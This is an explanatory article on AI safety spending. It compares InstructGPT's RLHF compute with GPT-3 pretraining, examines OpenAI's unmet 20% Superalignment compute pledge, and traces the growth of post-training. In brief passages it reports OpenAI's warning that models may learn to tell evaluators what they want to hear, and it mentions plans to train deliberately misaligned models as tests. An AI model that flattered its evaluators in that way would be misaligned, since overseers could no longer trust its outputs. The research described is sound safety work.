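# What AI safety work costs in compute and staff, compared with frontier training budgets

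## What counts as safety work, and what it is measured against

AI safety work is the research, engineering and policy work an AI developer does to try to keep its models from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. It requires staff and time on the same chips the developer needs for its next model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, rarely publish what they spend on safety. Comparisons between that spending and the cost of building a frontier model are therefore scattered and use different units.

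The largest cost of a frontier model is compute, the processing that AI chips do. Researchers measure it in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money. For large amounts they also use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training begins with pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training after that, including instruction tuning on sample requests and answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model for users.

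Three published figures for safety's share of compute can't be compared directly, because each divides a different kind of work by a different total. In 2022, human-feedback training for OpenAI's InstructGPT used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to safety research. Anthropic's figure for 2026 is 6% of research compute in one week.

The cost of safety work matters because companies compete. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. A company can keep up with its rivals if the tax is small, but a large tax gives every company a reason to leave safety work to others.

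For some risks, the least careful developer sets the level of danger for everybody. Suppose five companies offer models that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and four of them block such requests. The amateur goes to the fifth, so the money the other four spent has bought little protection against that danger. Other risks depend more on the individual company. Harm from faults in a popular product depends mostly on the company that makes it, and a careless company with weak models can do less damage than a careless one at the frontier. Where the least careful developer does set the risk, the useful number is what it would cost a laggard, a developer that adopts fewer safety measures than the leading companies, to catch up with them, rather than average safety spending across the industry. Laggards may be rich or poor, so the same cost can be a much heavier burden for one than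 for another.

### Kinds of safety work

At least six activities could count as AI safety work. Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue what their developers intend. Safety training applies these methods to a model before release, often through RLHF. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for bad behaviour, such as deception. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs for misuse while it serves users. Security staff guard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Policy staff write usage rules and safety frameworks, and deal with governments.

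Few of these categories can be cleanly separated from other work. RLHF teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but also makes it more helpful and pleasant to use, so two companies can classify the same training run differently, one as safety and the other as product development. Security protects trade secrets as well as protecting the public from a stolen model. One department may use a test of hacking skill as a warning, while another uses it to measure progress. Companies also define safety work differently. OpenAI's pledge concerned research on controlling systems much smarter than people, a far narrower category than the six above.

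The activities also fall in different parts of a budget. Alignment research and safety training use research compute. Safeguard classifiers run whenever customers use the model, so most of their cost is for serving and is not counted in research compute. Policy work is nearly all salaries and does not appear in any compute figure.

### Possible totals, and an invented company

A safety share is safety compute, staff or money divided by a stated total. The smallest total in common use is the final training run, which includes both pretraining and post-training of the released version of a model. R&D compute adds experiments, data generation and models that the company never released. All compute is R&D compute plus serving. R&D spending is the cost of R&D compute plus researchers' pay and other research costs. All staff is the company's total headcount, used for comparison with the number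 of people in safety jobs. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A company spends 100 units in a year: 10 on the final training run, 50 on other R&D compute, 30 on serving customers and 10 on staff, all researchers. Three units of its R&D compute go to safety.

| Total | Units | Safety share |
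|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10 | 30% |
| R&D compute | 60 | 5% |
| R&D spending | 70 | 4.3% |
| All compute | 90 | 3.3% |
| All spending | 100 | 3% |

Every percentage in the table is correct, but a press officer would cite the 30% and a critic the 3%. The 30% differs from the others because the 3 units of safety compute need not have been part of the final run. It is a ratio of two separate amounts of compute, so it can exceed 100%.

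If the company also spends 2 of its serving units on safeguard classifiers and 1 of its staff units on safety researchers, safety spending doubles to 6% of all spending, while the safety share of R&D compute stays at 5%.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has estimated how much some of these totals differed at OpenAI in 2024. It started from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. The reports put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion "amortized over multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch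 AI then added the two and got about $5 billion of R&D compute.

The institute next estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of them, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into a dollar cost. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute. The rest of that spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and preparatory runs.

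The spending figures included a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year schedule is a guess. A three-year schedule would put R&D compute at $6 billion and the final runs at about 8% of it. The GPT-4.5 estimate is less certain. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The exact figure of one tenth is therefore unreliable, but final runs were a small part of R&D compute across the whole range.

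Accounts leaked in June 2026 put OpenAI's 2024 R&D spending at $7.81 billion and its total costs at $12.48 billion. Zitron reported these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that he said the Financial Times had independently verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to reserve judgement on leaked numbers until OpenAI publishes its own.

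| Total for OpenAI, 2024 | Amount | Final runs as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | about $5 billion | 10% |
| All compute | about $6.8 billion | 7% |
| R&D spending | $7.81 billion | 6% |
| All costs | $12.48 billion | 4% |

The shares are rough because the rows mix an outside estimate with company accounts, and the two may assign the same chips to different years. The cost lines Zitron published are cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative costs, with no separate line for safety.

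### Newer figures

One company in one year is thin evidence. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures to repeat the exercise. They converted operations into money with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

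Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% on chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $12 million to $56 million, so the method gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. For reinforcement learning, they assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the article's main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

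Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is a guess within a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the R&D compute behind those models. Final runs would make up a somewhat larger share of operations actually performed than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs and idle periods.

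Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. They differ much more clearly in scale, with OpenAI spending $5 billion on R&D compute, Z.ai $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. A hypothetical safety programme with a fixed cost of $50 million would have taken 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget, 23% of Z.ai's and 35% of MiniMax's. A measure whose cost grows with the size of the model would spread the burden more evenly.

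Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows OpenAI's reported cloud bill rising from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. A safety budget fixed at 5% of the 2024 bill would be about 2% of the 2025 bill, so a safety share needs to be stated with both the total and its year. The division of the 2025 bill is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits it roughly evenly between R&D and inference, with a higher R&D share the year before. In the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, which puts R&D closer to two thirds. Zitron guessed that the larger payment was mostly for training, but some of it may have bought services other than compute.

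Anthropic's numbers became public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the figures for the first half of that year. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Internal use includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude for their daily work, so including it in "R&D compute" lowers the calculated share spent on safety. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and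 serving.

The prospectus suggests that Epoch AI's earlier estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending, based on press reports, was about 7% too low on compute and 23% too low on total expenses. Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion for compute ($4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference) and $9.7 billion in total. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Part of the gap in total expenses may come from accounting, since Epoch AI had worked back from a projected loss that excluded depreciation and similar charges.

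Even a lab's total compute has no agreed definition. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for it and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI followed each company's practice and estimated that this choice could change its compute estimates for the two companies by 10% to 25%. Compute is harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because they share chips with parent companies that also run advertising and recommendation systems. For DeepMind at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Even if DeepMind published exactly how much compute it uses for safety, outsiders could only estimate safety's share of its total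 compute to within a factor of 2.5.

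## InstructGPT: human-feedback training at under 2% of pretraining compute

The oldest of the three compute figures is also the easiest to check, because OpenAI published both numbers in the ratio. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into a family of models named InstructGPT. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, and its output often had little to do with what a user wanted. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of further story assignments. They wanted a model that followed instructions, gave true answers and avoided harm.

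The InstructGPT researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights). The compute figures are for the largest, which has the same size and design as GPT-3.

### The training method

The method has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contract workers called labellers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, most written by the labellers and the rest sent in by customers.

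The second step produced a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and did so for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

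loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means that the reward model gives even odds on which answer a labeller would prefer, and a gap of 2 means 88% for the higher-scoring one.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers repeated this for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts. A model can drift towards answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, so they subtracted a penalty from the score for moving far from the supervised model.

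Plain PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the researchers also built a variant, PPO-ptx, that mixes pretraining text back in. Its training maximises

reward − β × (drift from the supervised model) + γ × (log-likelihood of pretraining text)

where β and γ are weights that the researchers chose. Plain PPO sets γ to zero. PPO-ptx set it to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning. "InstructGPT" normally means this mixed variant.

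### The ratio

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx) | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both | 64.9 | 1.8% |
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |

The two fine-tuning runs took about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, or about 1.8% of the 3.1 × 10^23 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of the models, gives the share as "less than 2%".

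Adding the two runs gives a slightly inexact total because the reinforcement learning did not start from the supervised model in the table. That model was a baseline for comparison and made 16 passes through the demonstrations. The reinforcement learning started from another copy of GPT-3, which had made only two passes. Because the reinforcement learning accounts for most of the compute, at 60 petaflop/s-days, the total for the finished model is still between 1.65% and 1.8% of pretraining compute.

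Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to mixing in pretraining text to repair side effects. Ouyang and colleagues report that this doubled the time reinforcement learning took. If compute rose in proportion to time, human-feedback training itself used about 30 petaflop/s-days, or 0.8% of pretraining compute, and the repair used about another 30.

### Costs outside the ratio

The compute for two training runs is only part of what InstructGPT cost. The researchers say that data collection and all their training runs, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they give no figure. Their appendices and OpenAI's later statements allow some rough estimates.

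Training the reward model took very little compute. The researchers used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT models of every size and trained it in one pass through the rankings. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Even if every prompt had come with nine answers, and each prompt and answer together had filled the 2,000-token limit, the run would have needed about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day, less than 0.01% of GPT-3's pretraining. Keeping the reward model small saved compute, because one with 175 billion parameters would have greatly increased the amount needed for reinforcement learning.

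Experimental runs matter more. At the largest size, the researchers tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning but only two for reinforcement learning, citing limited compute. If each trial ran to the end, these runs used 5 × 4.9 + 2 × 60 = 144.5 petaflop/s-days, or 4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. That total excludes the many trials on smaller models. The GPT-3 figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days also excludes earlier experiments, since it covers only one run.

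OpenAI also hired about 40 contract labellers through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or about 500 hours per labeller. The pay is not public, but suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3's training run cost $12 million and labelling cost $10 an hour. The two fine-tuning runs would then have cost about $214,000 and the labelling $200,000, so counting only compute would leave out nearly half of the total. Labelling was expensive enough to affect the research. Most comparisons were each judged by only one labeller "for cost reasons".

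Researchers' time is the hardest item to price. The published paper has 20 authors, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Jan Leike, who led that team with Ryan Lowe, later guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. He included software, hiring and managing labellers, compute and researchers' effort, and called the guess "pretty rough". His estimate is several times higher than the 1.8% figure, and it better reflects what the project cost because it covers more than compute.

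Leike also thought that most of this cost did not depend on the size of the model. If so, a percentage measured on GPT-3 does not carry over to other developers. The same effort would be 50% to 200% of the development cost of a model a tenth as expensive, and 0.5% to 2% for one ten times as expensive. Leike noted that in practice companies spend more on aligning their larger models because more is at stake commercially. Later projects also take less time because they inherit code and data. The full process took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model in three.

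### Losses on standard tests

The researchers called the drop in test scores after human-feedback training an "alignment tax". The table gives the largest models' scores on five tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2, DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. The last column shows the share of plain PPO's drop in scores that mixing in pretraining text recovered.

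| Test | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 88% |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | all, plus a gain |

PPO-ptx recovered more of the lost performance when the prompt included worked examples, matching GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and regaining about three quarters of the loss on DROP. The abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" fairly describes most of these results, but not DROP without examples, where PPO-ptx scored 45% below GPT-3. The supervised model did no better on that test, scoring 15.8, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole cause. Some of the drop may be due to format, because DROP is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer and a chattier model loses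 points for extra words. The researchers did not test that explanation.

A simpler remedy, raising the penalty for drifting to as much as 100 times its default, did not restore the scores on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The mixed variant, PPO-ptx, also had drawbacks. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest PPO-ptx model gave true and informative answers 69% of the time in the standard question format, compared with 75% for the largest plain PPO model and 25% for GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining text can also bring back unwanted behavior that the feedback was meant to remove.

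Some customers found InstructGPT's writing much less creative than that of the original models. OpenAI admitted it had not realised this from its own benchmark tests.

### Is alignment cheap?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for existing language models, "the cost of increasing model alignment is modest relative to pretraining". They also claimed that such work was a better investment than larger models, but limited that claim to the tasks OpenAI's customers had at the time. The figure of under 2% supports these limited conclusions, but not the broader idea that making AI safe takes about 2% of the resources needed to build it.

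InstructGPT's human-feedback training also made the model more useful. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its paying customers. A researcher commenting on the release in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work to "even purely capabilities focused folks", since a model with about a hundredth of the parameters had performed as well. Leike described the usability tax as significantly negative for most uses, meaning that the training improved usability rather than reducing it. A company doesn't need a safety motive to fund training that improves its product this much, so the low cost is little evidence of what companies would spend on measures that only reduce risk.

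The training also focused less on preventing harm than the word "alignment" suggests. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. The resulting model usually followed instructions, even harmful ones. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the largest model scored 0.196 to GPT-3's 0.233 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but 0.400 to GPT-3's 0.285 when it asked for offensive text. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 only produced more questions. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and left training models to refuse for later work.

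There is a good case for counting the original RLHF research as safety work, but a much weaker one for counting every later training run. OpenAI's Alignment team did the research as part of a programme that had run for years before it reached a product, and it cut the rate at which the model made up facts from 41% to 21% in tasks such as summarising. A useful test for any training run is whether a company with no interest in safety would have paid for it. Such a company would almost certainly have paid for InstructGPT's, but it would have little reason to pay for training a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions, beyond avoiding lawsuits and bad press. On this test, only the additional training for refusals and similar goals belongs in a safety share, and that amount can't be worked out from the InstructGPT figures.

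RLHF relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected this to fail as models took on work that people struggle to check, such as finding every flaw in a large body of code, and warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. The company wrote in 2022 that it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, though it saw the method as a building block. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The 1.8% is therefore the compute used for a method that its own developers thought inadequate for the risks that most concern alignment researchers, and nobody knows how much an adequate method would need.

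Even a large alignment tax could turn out to be affordable. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a case where AI systems do the alignment research for each new generation of models. Suppose this research would take 1% of a new model's development cost if the AI doing it were under no safety restrictions, and the restrictions make it eleven times as expensive, a tax of 1,000%. The research would still take only 11% of the development cost. The argument depends on the 1% being right and on the tax not compounding from one generation to the next. Leike offered the case as an illustration, and neither number was measured.

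### Post-training since 2022

InstructGPT is one model from a period when post-training was a small final stage of training. In about late 2024, developers began putting large amounts of compute into reasoning training, an additional phase of reinforcement learning in which a model practises solving hard problems. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the resulting models have improved fastest in mathematics and coding.

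Published ratios are still rare, but those that exist are far above 2%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, set a compute budget for post-training its V3.2 model that exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the base model had, and that it scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on that same base. The blog calls this the only plain disclosure of its kind by a lab. The claim is second-hand and concerns a specialised coding model, so it shows how high the ratio can go rather than what is typical.

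| Model | Post-training compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% |

The companies in the table have different products and may draw the line between training stages in different places, so the table doesn't show a growth rate. Evidence about OpenAI itself points the same way but doesn't give a ratio. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter article, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all of its gains for 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcements neither confirm this nor rule it out. If it is right, OpenAI's main spending on better models over that period went into post-training, which had once used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

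Reinforcement learning could grow this quickly because it started so small. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says early reasoning training gave gains comparable to those of larger pretraining runs for a tiny fraction of the cost. Growth this fast was unlikely to last, since a stage that takes up most of the budget can only grow as fast as the budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not sustain their rate of scaling.

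The rise may still continue, but more slowly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) presents a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from its size, pretraining data and reinforcement-learning compute. For each model size and each of 260 compute budgets, the researchers compared 400 ways to divide the budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. At low budgets, pretraining contributed most to how often a model solved a problem on its first attempt. The largest budget was 10^21 operations, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's pretraining compute, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating a long way.

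Counting operations probably understates the shift in spending. During reinforcement learning, a model is generating answers much of the time, and chips run at a lower fraction of their peak speed when generating text than when training on it. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of the ranges in their main text, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A developer that divided its operations equally between the two stages would spend two thirds of its training money on reinforcement learning.

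Most of that money goes toward capability because of what the training rewards. InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences, which gave at least some weight to honesty and harmlessness. In reasoning training, the reward typically depends on whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Developers can scale up such rewards because they take little compute to calculate and are hard to dispute, but they don't measure whether the model should have helped. This training can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it any more reluctant to exploit them.

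Suppose a developer in 2022 used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1.8 for human-feedback training. A few years later, it uses the same amounts and adds 98.2 units of reinforcement learning on coding problems. Post-training's share of training compute has risen from under 2% to 50%, so treating post-training as a proxy for safety work would show a large increase. But the developer has done no additional safety work, and human-feedback training has fallen to 0.9% of the total.

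Separating alignment compute from the rest of training is becoming harder, even for someone with full access to the training records. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* explains that for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of V3.2, the company merged reasoning, agentic and alignment training into one stage of reinforcement learning. (Agentic training teaches a model to carry out tasks with tools over many steps.) DeepSeek merged them because a model trained on one goal after another tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. But a merged stage has no separate alignment run whose compute can be measured. DeepSeek could still split the total by the number of prompts of each type, or by the tokens the model generated for them, but the two methods would give different safety shares.

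## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of its compute to the problem. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received the compute. OpenAI maintains that the pledge still stands. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI promised less than most people who quote the figure assume.

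### The wording

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post published on 5 July 2023. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and were to lead the new team together.

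Sutskever and Leike's plan needed a great deal of compute. They expected RLHF to fail for superintelligent systems, so they wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a vast scale. They would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging, and search its behaviour and inner workings for problems. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their methods caught the worst cases. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, the same period as the pledge. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

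Sutskever and Leike were less clear about who would receive the compute. Under the post's title, they introduce the new team and then promise the compute to "this effort", so a reader could easily conclude that the team would get all of it. In the main text, they promise the compute to solving the problem. They describe the team as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but say the company expects "many teams" to contribute.

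Neither passage covers safety work in general. OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Human-feedback training for a commercial model and screening users' requests for abuse would not have counted towards the 20%.

### How much compute it covered

The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out and wrote that the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027. OpenAI has since agreed to buy far more compute, which the pledge doesn't cover. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and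 at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

"Secured" is vague too. OpenAI may have meant only the chips it was already using, or it may have included capacity a supplier had promised but not delivered. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power and invested $10 billion in the company in 2023 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so the undelivered part could have been large.

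OpenAI gave no schedule either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2024), cites one person familiar with the team as saying that there had never been clear rules for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last.

A simple model shows how much the interpretation of the pledge matters. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplies 1 unit a year, it supplies 4 units over the four years. Giving alignment 20% of that compute every year comes to 0.8 units, while giving it 5% a year comes to 0.2. OpenAI's total compute grows over the same period, adding up to 15 units if it doubles every year (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) or 40 if it triples (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

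OpenAI does not publish how fast its compute grows, but its reported cloud bill rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four years at that pace would total about 23 units. The rate is only a rough guide because it covers a single year and measures spending rather than compute. A dollar tends to buy more computing each year, so compute probably grew faster than the bill.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all compute if it doubles yearly | If it grows 2.4-fold | If it triples |
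|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 3 to 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute each year | 0.8 | 5.3% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 compute each year | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

If OpenAI's compute grew 2.4-fold a year, a fifth of its total over four years would be nearly six times the amount pledged under the more generous of the two fixed readings. Even under that reading, alignment's 0.2 units a year would fall from 20% of OpenAI's compute in the first year to 1.4% in the fourth.

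The pledge would take an even smaller share of OpenAI's compute if most of it came late. If OpenAI gave alignment 1% or 2% of its July 2023 compute in each of the first three years, it would have to provide another 14% to 17% in the fourth, which is only about 1% of what it would have by then. Waiting is reasonable in one respect, because the automated researcher had to exist before it could use much compute. But the research would then come after several generations of more capable models.

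The model assumes that all the compute secured by July 2023 was already running and stayed in service until 2027. A check in dollars avoids the assumptions about growth. *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz valued the pledged compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or 3.7% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 and 1.5% of its 2025 cloud bill. The true value may have been higher, but these shares are closer to the fixed readings in the table than to 20%.

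### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, ten months after the pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request extra chips, called "flex" compute within the company. The sources said that the leadership routinely refused the team's requests, even though the team's total use never came near the promised level. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

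Quarterly budgets help explain how a company can miss a target like this without cancelling it. Unless someone converts a four-year promise into a minimum for each quarter, the team has to compete for chips with products and the next model every three months, and it can lose every time while the promise formally remains in force.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. The first account points to a power struggle, while the second suggests that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge.

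The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

On 14 May 2024, Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote on X on 17 May (the date given in Warren and Trahan's 2024 letter to Altman) that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account is on the record, but it is milder than the anonymous ones and includes no percentage.

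Farrow and Marantz published the first percentage two years later. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of it was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

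The profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The 1–2% figure, however, comes from what those four people said. Some of them may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent. The reports' agreement is still good evidence that the team received far less than 20%.

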